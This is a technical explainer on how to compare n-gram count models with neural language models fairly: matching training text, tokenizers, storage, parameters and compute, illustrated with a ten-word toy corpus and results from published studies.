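# Matching training text, storage, parameters and compute when comparing n-gram and neural language models

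## Count models, neural models and what each one uses up

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model gets its probabilities by counting how often such sequences occur in a body of text, the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the mathematics to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 used pairs and triples of letters to predict whether the next letter in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* would be a vowel or a consonant. N-gram models were still the dominant technology when Chen and Goodman (1998) compared the main variants in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. Neural networks have since replaced them and are the basis of all of today's large language models.

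N-gram models are still used as a baseline for neural language models. A network trained to predict text may have learned something about grammar or the world, or it may hold an elaborate summary of which tokens tend to follow which. One way to find out is to compare it with an n-gram model, which has only those statistics. But the two kinds of model use different resources, so whoever compares them has to decide what to match to make the comparison fair.

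### A count model from ten words

Take as the whole corpus the words *the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept*. That is ten tokens and seven distinct words. A bigram model (n = 2) predicts each token from the one before it, a trigram model (n = 3) from the two before it. The tokens before the predicted one are its history, and an n-gram model uses only the last n − 1 of them. The estimate is a ratio of counts:

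P(next token | history) = count(history + next token) ÷ count(history)

The word *the* occurs three times, twice before *cat* and once before *mat*, so the bigram model has P(cat | the) = 2/3 and P(mat | the) = 1/3. The pair *the cat* occurs twice, once before *sat* and once before *slept*, so the trigram model has P(sat | the cat) = 1/2 and P(slept | the cat) = 1/2. The pair *on the* occurs once, before *mat*, so P(mat | on the) = 1.

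Every other word after *on the* therefore gets probability zero, including *cat*, although *sat on the cat* is acceptable English. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. More text only partly solves this problem. Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, searched the Google Books n-grams for "I like llama" and found no occurrences.

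The general remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability away from n-grams that occurred and gives it to those that did not. Back-off distributes that probability using estimates from a shorter history. One simple method, absolute discounting, subtracts a fixed amount from every nonzero count. The calculation below for *cat* after *on the* uses a discount of 0.5, a round number chosen for the example; in practice, people estimate the discount from the data.

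1. The single count of *on the mat* drops from 1 to 0.5. That frees half of the probability after *on the*, and the bigram model decides how to share it out.
2. In the bigram model, *the cat* keeps (2 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5 and *the mat* keeps (1 − 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.167. The remaining third goes to all seven words in proportion to their plain frequency. *Cat* makes up two tokens in ten, so it receives another 0.067, for a total of 0.567.
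3. The trigram model's answer for *cat* is half of that, about 0.283. *Mat* ends at 0.6, down from 1, and the other five words share what is left.

This version is strictly speaking interpolation, because it mixes the shorter history into every prediction. A pure back-off model uses the shorter history only when the longer n-gram has a zero count. A simpler method, stupid back-off, skips the discounting and multiplies the shorter history's ratio by a constant, usually 0.4. In the toy corpus it gives *mat* a score of 1 and *cat* a score of 0.27. These add up to more than 1, so the scores are not probabilities and the error measures below do not apply to them.

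Kneser–Ney smoothing, the standard method, changes how the single-word probabilities in the last step are calculated. Chen and Goodman explain it with the word *Francisco*, which may be frequent in a corpus but occur only after *San*. A model that has backed off to single words should therefore give it a low probability after any other word. Kneser–Ney does this by weighting a word by the number of different words it follows, not by how often it occurs. In the toy corpus, *cat* likewise follows only *the*, so its single-word probability falls from 2/10 to 1/8. Chen and Goodman also introduced a modified version, with separate discounts for n-grams seen once, twice, and three or more times. It beat every other method they tested, so a comparison that uses a cruder method puts the count model at a disadvantage. According to *Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* (2018), all the major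 software packages support the modified version.

### What a neural model does instead

A neural language model stores a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of counts. It uses them in a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that turns a history into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin describe training as going through the corpus position by position. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The usual architecture is the transformer, which uses a history of thousands of tokens or more, while a trigram model uses two.

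Count models and neural models also differ in how they estimate the probability of unseen sequences. In Cho's example, a corpus contains *chases a cat*, *chases a dog* and *chases a rabbit*, but never *chases a llama*. A person can see that *llama* would fit because it is also an animal. A count model can back off to how often *llama* follows *a*, but the three trigrams it stored contribute nothing to the estimate, because *cat* and *llama* are separate entries. A neural model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. If *llama* occurs elsewhere in sentences like those containing other animals, its probability after *chases a* can rise even without an example of *chases a llama*.

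### Scoring both kinds on the same text

Both models produce probabilities, so we can test both by measuring how much probability they assign to the actual tokens in held-out text, which is text not used to train either model. The loss on a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits. In the smoothed toy model, the loss after *on the* is 0.74 bits for *mat* and 1.82 bits for *cat*. The average loss per token is the cross-entropy. A model that assigns a text probability P can be used to compress that text to about −log₂ P bits, so the cross-entropy is roughly the compressed size per token.

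Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 100 means the model does as well, on average, as one choosing evenly among 100 tokens. Jurafsky and Martin trained three count models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Single-word frequencies gave a perplexity of 962, bigrams 170 and trigrams 109. The corresponding cross-entropies are 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word, so using the previous word lowered cross-entropy by about 2.5 bits, and adding the word before it lowered it by about another 0.6.

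Perplexity is an average per token, and this causes trouble as soon as two models cut text into tokens differently. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model tested on a script absent from its training text. Its tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, breaks the unfamiliar text into many tiny pieces, the total loss is spread over more tokens, and perplexity comes out too low for a language the model does not know at all. The usual repair is to divide by something the tokenizer cannot change, the number of bytes in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

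bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2)

Nats are the units of a loss computed with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 turns them into bits.

Perplexity per token depends on how much text each token covers. *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyses a contest in building small language models, whose baseline entry scored 1.2244 bits per byte. The baseline's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and averages about 2.4 bytes per token, so the model needs 1.2244 × 2.4 ≈ 2.94 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 2 to the power 2.94, or about 7.7. Other entries used tokenizers with 8,192 tokens, at about 3.7 bytes each. A model with one of those and the same 1.2244 bits per byte would need 4.53 bits per token, a perplexity of about 23. The two models would compress the text equally well, but comparing their perplexities would wrongly suggest that one was three times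 as good as the other.

Older results for count models are often reported per word. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) converts bits per byte to word-level perplexity by multiplying by the average number of bytes per space-separated word, then raising 2 to the power of the result.

Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, though several papers call the measure "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) objects that the score depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces per byte and how many bits the model needs for each token. A uniform model, which gives every token the same probability, shows this. With the smaller vocabulary above, it needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 bits per byte. With the larger, it needs 13 bits per token, or about 3.5 bits per byte. The larger vocabulary gives the better score even though neither model has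 learned anything. Bits per byte therefore allows a comparison across tokenizers, but it compares each model together with its tokenizer. To compare the models alone, both sides should use the same tokenizer.

### The resources, and why they do not line up

Five resources come up in these comparisons.

| Resource | Measure for a count model | Measure for a neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens in the corpus, and the number of passes over it |
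| Stored entries or parameters | N-grams kept, summed over all lengths | Weights, with or without the token vectors |
| Bytes | Size of the finished model on disk or in memory | The same |
| Training compute | Operations or machine time for counting and sorting | Operations or machine time for gradient descent |
| Prediction compute | Table lookups per token | Arithmetic operations per token |

A stored entry is one n-gram kept in the model, with its count or probability and any back-off weight, the number that scales the shorter history's prediction. An entry can therefore hold two numbers as well as the n-gram's identity, whereas a parameter is one number. Neither the number of entries nor the number of parameters determines a model's size in bytes, because the values can be stored at different precisions and compressed. Jurafsky and Martin note that large count models routinely store each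 probability in 4 to 8 bits, and the baseline in *Parameter Golf* likewise stores each weight in 8 bits and then compresses the file. Description length, a further measure, adds the bits needed to transmit the model to the bits needed to correct its errors. To estimate the compute used in prediction, *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) uses a common approximation of two operations per token for each parameter, excluding the token vectors. A network with 100 million such parameters does about 200 million operations per token, while a trigram model looks up a few entries.

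The deeper mismatch is that a neural model's designer fixes the number of weights before training, whatever the size of the corpus, while a count model's size depends on the corpus, the order n and any cutoff. The ten-word corpus has 7 distinct words, 8 distinct bigrams and 8 distinct trigrams, so a bigram model has 15 entries and a trigram model 23. A cutoff discards n-grams that occur fewer than a minimum number of times. Dropping every bigram and trigram that occurs only once leaves 8 entries, the seven words and *the cat*. Adding *on the mat* to the end of the corpus brings the trigram model without a cutoff to 26 entries. An index called a suffix array can avoid the table by counting n-grams on request, but then the corpus has to stay in storage.

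Jurafsky and Martin write that the parameters of an n-gram model grow exponentially with n. This is true of the number of possible n-grams, but the number a model stores has a much lower limit, set by the length of its training text. They count 884,647 tokens and 29,066 distinct words in Shakespeare's works, which allows about 844 million possible bigrams. A text of that length contains only 884,646 bigrams, including repeats, so at least 99.9% of the possible ones never occur. A trigram model of Shakespeare has at most roughly 1.8 million entries, including its bigrams and single words, and a cutoff that drops rare n-grams can only lower that number.

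A transformer with 100 million weights trained on Shakespeare has far more parameters than a trigram model trained on the same text has entries. Each increase in n adds fewer than 900,000 entries, so a count model of equal size would need n-grams more than a hundred tokens long, nearly all of them seen only once and useless for predicting new text. A much larger corpus would supply enough entries, but the two models would no longer share the same training text. Shrinking the network to 1.8 million weights instead would match the trigram model's number of entries, though not necessarily its size in bytes. The network might still do up to 3.6 million operations per token, while the trigram model does a few lookups. Matching compute as well would leave the network with only a handful of weights.

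## Deciding what to hold equal from the claim being tested

No comparison can match all five resources at once, so the claim being tested should determine which ones to hold equal. The claim that a neural model "only compresses token statistics" is too vague to do this. The writer Ted Chiang popularised a version of it in 2023 when he compared large language models to a blurry JPEG of the text on the web. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that compression may be how a network forms the representations that guide its behaviour. Both sides can therefore call this compression and still disagree about what the network does.

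Splitting the claim into four makes it testable. In every row below, both models predict the same held-out text, and the one with the lower average loss wins.

| Claim | Hold equal | Leave free | Neural win | Tie | Neural loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reproduction: counts of its training text can reproduce its predictions | Training text, tokenizer | Table size, n, lookup time | False for the count rules tried | Open until someone compares the predictions token by token | These rules do not reproduce it; cruder ones might |
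| (b) Learning: it learns no more from a text than counting does | Training text, tokenizer, scored tokens | Size, compute, passes over the text | This network learned more | Neither has an advantage on this text | This network, trained this way, learned less |
| (c) Density: it holds no more predictive information per byte or per parameter | Bytes, or stored numbers | Training text, n, pruning, precision | The network is denser at this size | Equal density at this size | The counts are denser at this size |
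| (d) Storage: it is only a cheaper way to store the counts | Training text, tokenizer, the full table as reference | Bytes on both sides, to compare afterwards | The network adds something the table lacks | Supports the claim if the predictions also match and the network is smaller | The network is not a faithful copy |

The reproduction claim is about the network's outputs, so the direct test compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the models have different average losses on the same tokens, their predictions must differ somewhere, but equal losses don't show that the predictions match, because one model may do better on names and the other on grammar. The test can't limit the table's size, since the claim sets no limit on how much storage the counts use.

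The counts also have to come from the network's own training text. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared 5-gram scores with the predictions of Pythia, a family of transformers of different sizes, on about 3,000 sentence openings. The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. But the 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia, while Pythia was trained on a different corpus, the Pile, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in text.

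Correlations can also be too coarse to show that the counts from a network's training corpus reproduce its predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the log-probability a network gives a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. At an early peak in training, these explained 86 to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. Later they still explained at least half, with the largest drop in the largest models. But the fit hardly changed when the counts came from a corpus the network had not trained on, so it can't show that the training corpus's counts in particular reproduce the predictions.

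A test of the learning claim gives both models the same training text and lets each be any size. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained GPT-2 networks and Kneser–Ney 5-gram models on the same transcripts of speech around young children. They scored both only on words that occurred in training, because the 5-gram model treats all unknown words as one symbol while GPT-2 has to spell them out. With a fixed training setup, the larger GPT-2 network did worse than the 5-gram model at 800,000 words of training text and better at 1.6 million. After tuning, it already did better at 800,000. If a neural model does worse in such a test, the result therefore applies only to that network and the way it was trained.

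Results on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 860,000 training words, changed in the same way. *Investigation of Back-off Based Interpolation Between Recurrent Neural Network and N-gram* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reported a perplexity of 141.5 for a 5-gram model and 150.8 for a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reported that an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, had a perplexity 34% below the 143 of a Kneser–Ney n-gram model.

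That experiment also showed whether the network won by using a longer history or by making better estimates from the same history. An LSTM restricted to the last eight words did as well as one with the full history, while Kneser–Ney gained nothing from going beyond n = 5. On this corpus, then, the advantage came from better estimates. A test of the learning claim for a given length of history should restrict the network in the same way.

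Testing the density claim means doing the reverse, fixing model size and letting each builder choose the training text. A small corpus may not fill the count model's size budget, as with Shakespeare, so its builder should be allowed more text. If the text were also held equal, the test would combine learning and density, and a win could come from either. The result applies only to the size tested, and the model that wins per byte may not win per parameter.

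The storage claim is that the network gives the same predictions as the table and takes up fewer bytes. Mixing the two models is a quick way to check whether the predictions are the same. When Chen and colleagues averaged their two models' probabilities, with a weight tuned on other text, perplexity fell to 118.3. If the network had been a faithful copy of the 5-gram table, perplexity would have stayed at 141.5. The network must have added something, even if only better estimates for rare words. The same question is more practical for permanent combinations of networks and counts, such as the one in *The COUNT* (2026).

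### A ceiling or a matched rival

An n-gram model can serve as a ceiling or as a matched baseline. A ceiling shows the best that counting can do, so the model keeps every count from the training text, however large the table gets. *Infini-gram* (2024) also removes the limit on n. A matched baseline has the same budget as the network, so the comparison shows which of them uses that budget better. The reproduction and storage claims need a ceiling, and the density claim needs a matched baseline. For the learning claim, the full table of counts serves as both, because only the training text has to be matched.

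An estimate of the best that counting can do should include the strongest count models available, because a network that beats plain 5-grams may not beat those. Count models can use more than unbroken sequences. *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams* (2014) also counted sequences with some words left out. With very little training text, this lowered perplexity by up to 25.7% compared with modified Kneser–Ney smoothing.

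A network that beats an n-gram table of the same size also doesn't refute the claim that counts can reproduce the network's predictions. Jurafsky and Martin's bigram and trigram models have perplexities of 170 and 109. Suppose a network scored 140 and only the bigram table fit into the same number of bytes. The network would win the matched comparison, although trigram counts from the same text predict better than it does. The result would support only the claim that the network predicts better than counts when both have the same storage.

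If the network scores worse than a huge table, that does not establish the storage claim either. A worse score shows that the network's predictions differ from the table's, whereas a copy's would match. The network might be a poor copy, or it might work in some other way and do badly. A huge table can also score better because its corpus contains a passage of the test text. If the table was built from more text than the network was trained on, the comparison is even weaker evidence about what the network stored.

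### Is an unlimited table a fair opponent?

Critics can object that a size limit on the n-gram table makes the baseline unfairly weak. People who think token statistics account for a network's predictions don't claim that those statistics would fit in a file the size of the network's. Shrinking the table usually means discarding the rarest n-grams, so a network that outperforms it has beaten only an incomplete set of statistics.

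But an n-gram table with no size limit can hold the corpus itself. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that counting should work perfectly if n could cover many pages and every reasonable sentence occurred several times in the corpus. The predictions of such a table would match those of any good language model, however that model worked, so the match would not show how the network works. A network also cannot contain a table a thousand times its own size, at least not entry by entry.

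Defenders of the size limit can reply that it is the right test of whether the network stores the counts, because the network's size in bytes limits how much it can store. Those who favor the unlimited table can reply that no real corpus comes near the perfect case. *Deep Learning for Physicists* itself notes that a web search for a reasonable sentence usually finds no exact match, and gives 4 or 5 as the largest realistic n. New text therefore requires a rule for using partial matches, and a rule chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong.

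The choice of rule makes a large difference. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to match its predictions on new stories with counts from the training text. Each rule looked at up to seven preceding tokens, keeping some, dropping others and treating others as wildcards, which gave 378 distinct rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's.

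| How the rule is chosen | Same top token as the transformer |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance: the longest matching history (stupid back-off) | 56.7% |
| Afterwards: how many of the last tokens to use | 65.6% |
| Afterwards: which of the last tokens to keep | 71.1% |
| Afterwards: any of the 378 rules | 78.0% |

The first two rows use the same counts, so the nine-point difference between them comes entirely from choosing the history length after seeing the transformer's answer. The later rows add new kinds of counts but also more rules to choose from, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the counts themselves. Nguyen calls the matches descriptions rather than explanations because the method does not predict which rule will fit a given prediction. The 56.7% may underestimate what a fixed rule can do, since Nguyen left out Kneser–Ney smoothing for simplicity.

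The straw man objection is right that a test of the reproduction claim should allow a table of any size. A fair test instead limits the freedom to pick the rule afterwards, either by fixing it in advance or by training a program to choose it from the history alone, and then measures agreement on new text. Table size should be limited when testing the density claim, and when testing the storage claim once the predictions match.

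### Scoring seen and unseen histories separately

Even with a fixed rule, average loss is a weak test of the reproduction claim, because it includes many histories on which every good model should agree. Training pushes a network towards the ratios in the corpus, most strongly for frequent histories. Nguyen found that the transformer's predictions moved closer to those ratios as the history became more common. Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that models complete an n-gram with lower loss if it is more frequent in their training text. We would therefore expect agreement on common histories whether the network stores counts or does something else.

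When a history never occurred in the training text, a count model has no ratio to copy and must shorten the history, while a network may draw on similar ones. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested this difference with artificial sequences in which each token had its own probabilities for what came next. In one version, these probabilities were similar across tokens, so the tokens already observed helped predict what would follow a new one. The transformers came within 0.015 bits of the best possible prediction. In another version, the other tokens gave no useful information, and the best prediction treated every next token as equally likely. The transformer's excess loss there was about 0.0005 bits or less, compared with 0.07 to 0.41 bits for a prediction from token counts. A new token in this experiment was new to the sequence being read, so the results do not show what happens with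 histories missing from a training corpus.

On real text, Chen and colleagues broke down their Penn Treebank scores by the longest n-gram the count model could use for each word.

| Longest n-gram available | Words | 5-gram perplexity | Network perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,594 | 9,157.3 | 4,633.7 |
| 2 | 33,646 | 198.0 | 183.4 |
| 3 | 19,655 | 26.4 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 9,502 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 4,033 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
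| All | 82,430 | 141.5 | 150.8 |

The network did better on the groups in the first two rows, which contain 60% of the words, but worse overall. These groups depend on the word to be predicted as well as on its history, and this alone can produce such a pattern. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the network generalises to word sequences with few or no counts.

The smoothed count model of the ten-word corpus shows how grouping test words by the completed n-gram can mislead. Suppose that in new text *mat* and *cat* are equally likely after *on the* and nothing else ever follows. A perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit on either word. The count model's loss is 0.74 bits on *mat*, which completes a trigram from the corpus, and 1.82 bits on *cat*, which does not. The perfect model would therefore look weak on familiar material, although its average loss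 is lower, at 1 bit against 1.28. Both cases have the same history, so they belong in the same group.

The split should therefore use only what comes before the predicted token. For each held-out token, the evaluator finds the longest run of tokens immediately before it that occurs in the training text, and records that run's length and frequency. The evaluator then groups the held-out tokens by these two values and reports, for each group, both models' losses and how closely their predictions agree. Length matters because almost every single token occurs in the training text but almost no run of twenty does, so calling a context "unseen" is meaningful only if its length is given.

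An experiment with an artificial grammar shows what can go wrong if a test ignores the shorter histories. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on 95% of the strings the grammar allowed and tested them on strings that were not in the training set. Each string contained tokens from four categories in a fixed order, and each subgroup of the third category preceded only its own subgroup of the fourth. Although the test strings were new, their last step had appeared in training, so a bigram table built from the training strings would also put all its probability on the right subgroup. Success on this test is therefore not evidence against counting, but the networks' early mistakes are some evidence against it. In the network whose token vectors Wang and colleagues tracked, the broad categories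 had separated by step 24,000, but the smallest subgroups only by step 134,000. They conclude that networks first overgeneralise, treating all tokens of a category alike, and later correct this. A bigram table would not make that mistake, because the wrong pairs never occur in the training strings.

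## Using the same training text

Testing whether a neural network learns more from a text than an n-gram model does requires training both on the same text. Starting from the same files doesn't guarantee this, because each model usually comes with its own software, which splits text into tokens, drops rare words and handles duplicates in its own way.

### Preparing one text for both models

The safest approach is to do all the preparation once and give both models the result:

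1. Choose the documents. Set aside the test text, and some validation text for tuning.
2. Remove duplicate passages.
3. Remove training documents that overlap with the test text.
4. Split everything into tokens with one tokenizer and one vocabulary, and make both models predict every token of the test text, including the rare ones.
5. Count the text once. Report how many passes the network makes over it, and choose that number, like the network's size, on the validation text.

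Duplicates affect the two models differently. Kneser–Ney smoothing sets its discount D from the number of n-grams that occur exactly once, n₁, and exactly twice, n₂. Shareghi, Gerz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Some Love to Your n-grams*, give the usual formula, which simplifies to

D = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + 2n₂)

In the ten-word corpus *the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept*, seven bigrams occur once and one occurs twice, so the discount D is 7/9, or about 0.78. If a second copy of the text is added as a separate document, no bigram occurs only once, so D = 0 and the model reserves no probability for unseen bigrams, even though the ratios of counts are unchanged. For the same reason, a count model should go through its text only once. For a neural network, the second copy is a second pass, which often helps. But duplicates also change what a network learns. Jacobs and Grobol found that Pythia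 models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile agreed less with 5-gram scores than those trained on the original, with the largest difference in small models.

Overlap between the training and test text matters most when a count model uses long histories, because the model can then copy the rest of a test document from a duplicate in the training text. *Infini-gram* describes a filter that drops a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams also occur in the test material. In the Pile, the filter removed 1.3 million of 211 million documents, and about three quarters of those removed came from the code-hosting site GitHub. No filter can always tell whether a sentence that occurs in both texts is a leak or an ordinary quotation. Testing on text written after the training corpus was complete avoids most of the problem.

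A 5-gram model depends on how the text is tokenized. A model over words predicts from the previous four words, but a model over subword tokens predicts from the previous four tokens, which near the end of a long word such as *hippopotamus* may all belong to that word. The token model is also scored on completing words it has already seen part of, which is easier than predicting whole words. Texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which trains transformers, LSTMs and Kneser–Ney 5-grams on the same samples, notes that two corpora with similar word counts had substantially different token counts because their vocabularies differed in size.

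A neural model with a smaller vocabulary than the n-gram model has an easier task if it treats all other words as one "unknown" symbol, because it never has to predict which rare word comes next. Suppose one test word in a hundred is outside a 64,000-word vocabulary, on a benchmark with 770,000 distinct words. Choosing uniformly among the other 706,000 would add 19.4 bits for each such word, or 0.19 bits per word on average, which raises perplexity by 14%. Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, faced this problem on a benchmark of that size, where they could use only 64,000 words in their networks. They avoided the error by mixing each network with a full-vocabulary 5-gram model, so the perplexities they reported for that benchmark, in a table that also compares parameter counts, are for the mixtures and not the networks alone.

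Giving the count model the neural model's reduced vocabulary makes their scores comparable but can weaken the count model. When Shareghi and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times with the unknown symbol, the average perplexity of their Kneser–Ney 5-grams rose by 11%. The discount formula uses the numbers of words seen once and twice, and the replacement removes those words. Splitting rare words into smaller tokens with the same tokenizer for both models avoids the unknown symbol.

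### A grammar test with unequal training text

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used grammar test and compared one count model with three existing networks without this preparation. The test has 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one respect, such as *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

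| Model | Training tokens | Source of text | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 3.1 billion | News | 61.2% |
| LSTM | 83 million | Wikipedia | 69.8% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | Wikipedia | 69.6% |
| GPT-2 | About 8 billion (estimate) | Web pages | 81.5% |
| Individual people | – | – | 88.6% |

The LSTM beat the 5-gram model with about a thirty-seventh as much training text, so a larger corpus can't explain the result, though a different kind of text might. GPT-2 had more than twice as much text as the 5-gram model and almost a hundred times as much as the LSTM. Its 20-point lead over the 5-gram model therefore combines the effects of architecture, amount of text and type of text. Warstadt and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes. They also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on smaller samples, down to 125,000 tokens, and found that accuracy grew with the amount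 of text, though at very different rates for different grammatical rules.

In a later study, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) trained a 5-gram model on the same transcripts of speech to children as BabyBERTa, a small transformer. On Zorro, a test like BLiMP but with simpler words, BabyBERTa averaged 78.9% and the 5-gram model 63.4%. But the 5-gram model did better on 8 of Zorro's 23 sentence types, and on 18 of BLiMP's 67. Many of the items require only the last few words of context. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject–verb agreement, for example, the subject is right next to the verb, so a bigram model could pass.

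BabyBERTa's higher average score is better evidence than BLiMP's original comparison that the network learned something the n-gram counts don't capture. But the two models had different tasks. BabyBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, while a 5-gram model uses only the preceding words.

### How the ranking changes with more text

Training models on the same text at one corpus size shows how they rank only at that size. Williams and colleagues plotted performance against corpus size. They collected about 8 billion words of news and Wikipedia articles, removed repeated passages, and trained Kneser–Ney 5-grams and recurrent networks on random samples of increasing size. They tested the models on transcripts of TED talks because these were unlikely to overlap with the training text.

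The 5-gram model improved by less and less as the training text grew. An exponential curve fitted to the results levels off at a perplexity of about 73, which Williams and colleagues call a hard limit for 5-grams on this test. The largest recurrent network, with 8,192 hidden units (the numbers it carries forward from word to word), reached 57.5. Williams and colleagues conclude that even unlimited text would probably not let a 5-gram model match the network.

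The limit of 73 is an extrapolation from measurements that stop at 8 billion words. A curve of a different shape could fit them about as well and level off lower, or not at all. The limit was also fitted to random samples, whereas the best network trained on 1 billion words selected for their resemblance to TED talks. Williams and colleagues allow for this difference by taking another 15% off the 5-gram figure, the improvement they attribute to such selection. That lowers the limit to about 62, only 0.11 bits per word above the network.

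The margin is much larger in their direct comparison. With the same amount of training data, the network's perplexity was 48% lower than the 5-gram model's. This implies a perplexity of about 111 for the 5-gram model and a difference of nearly one bit per word. These networks are long out of date, and a current transformer would probably widen the gap.

A network with 2,048 hidden units stopped improving at about 4 billion words, and only a larger network benefited from more text. A fair curve therefore needs a suitable network at each corpus size. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* does this by using a small version of GPT-2 for 10 million words and a larger one for 30 million or more, because each had the lower validation loss at those sizes.

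Williams and colleagues also wrote that recurrent networks now had lower perplexity than 5-grams for any amount of training data. Shareghi and colleagues found the opposite on small corpora. They used 50 languages with about 40,000 sentences each, roughly the size of the Penn Treebank, and kept all rare words in the vocabulary. Besides modified Kneser–Ney, which has three discounts, they tested an extended version with five, for n-grams seen one, two, three, four, and five or more times. They also tested a Bayesian version, which doesn't limit the length of the history and learns extra smoothing parameters.

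| Perplexity | Test words absent from training text | Modified Kneser–Ney | Extended | Bayesian | LSTM | Network that reads characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1% | 533 | 454 | 391 | 494 | 371 |
| Chinese | 3.8% | 1,064 | 899 | 777 | 826 | 797 |
| Finnish | 17.6% | 2,611 | 2,318 | 2,143 | 4,263 | 2,236 |
| Average of 50 languages | 9.3% | 1,077 | 936 | 847 | 1,460 | 878 |

The extended model beat the LSTM in 42 of the 50 languages, and the Bayesian model beat it in 48. In English, the result depended on the smoothing method, since the LSTM beat modified Kneser–Ney but lost to both newer methods. The averages are less informative than the number of wins because a few languages with very high perplexities, such as Korean (10,063 for the LSTM), dominate them.

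When Shareghi and colleagues used corpora ten times as large, for Finnish, Czech and Dutch, the neural models had lower perplexities than the count models, as low as about half. Feng and Frank's network also outperformed Kneser–Ney as the text grew, and needed less text to do so after tuning, so there is no single corpus size at which networks become better.

The two kinds of model use additional text differently. A count model can use an n-gram after seeing it once, and smoothing gives it sensible estimates for n-grams it has not seen. More text then helps mainly when it contains sequences that also occur in the test text. A network starts with random word vectors and needs many examples before they are useful, but then a sentence about one animal can improve its predictions about others. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, separated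 these effects using artificial text generated by n-gram models. Simple smoothed counts beat transformers when the probabilities after each history were arbitrary, so that one history gave no information about another, but transformers beat even methods designed for n-gram models when the histories shared parameters.

Rare word forms, as well as corpus size, were a problem for the LSTM in the 50 languages. Finnish words have many forms, and an LSTM that stores a separate vector for each form has few examples from which to learn most of them. The character-level network can relate the forms to one another, and it nearly halved the LSTM's perplexity on the same text.

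Without matched text, a count model can beat a very large network. *Goldfish* (2024) compared bigram models with multilingual transformers by the probability they assigned to the second half of a sentence, a score that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The bigrams beat XGLM (4.5 billion parameters) in 24% of the languages it covers and BLOOM (7.1 billion) in 43%. But small transformers, each trained on a single language, beat the bigrams in every language. The large models more likely lost because they had learned little about those languages than because counting has a general advantage.

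### Counting trillions of tokens with a suffix array

Count models can use as much text as the largest networks if they store the text itself instead of a table of counts. *Infini-gram* does this with a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the ten-word corpus, the list is 7 (*and the cat slept*), 2 (*cat sat on …*), 9 (*cat slept*), 6, 4, 3, 10, 1, 8, 5. Sorting puts all occurrences of a sequence next to each other. *The* takes up the last three places in the list, and *the cat* takes up the first two of those, with positions 1 and 8. To count an n-gram, the program finds the first and last matches by repeatedly halving the list, then counts the places from first to last, including both. This works for any n, and each doubling of the corpus adds only about one step to a search.

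The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 to identify the token and 5 to give a position. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes, and building it took two days on one machine with 128 processors. A conventional table of all 5-grams in the same corpus would need 28 terabytes. This index and those for three other corpora together cover 5 trillion tokens.

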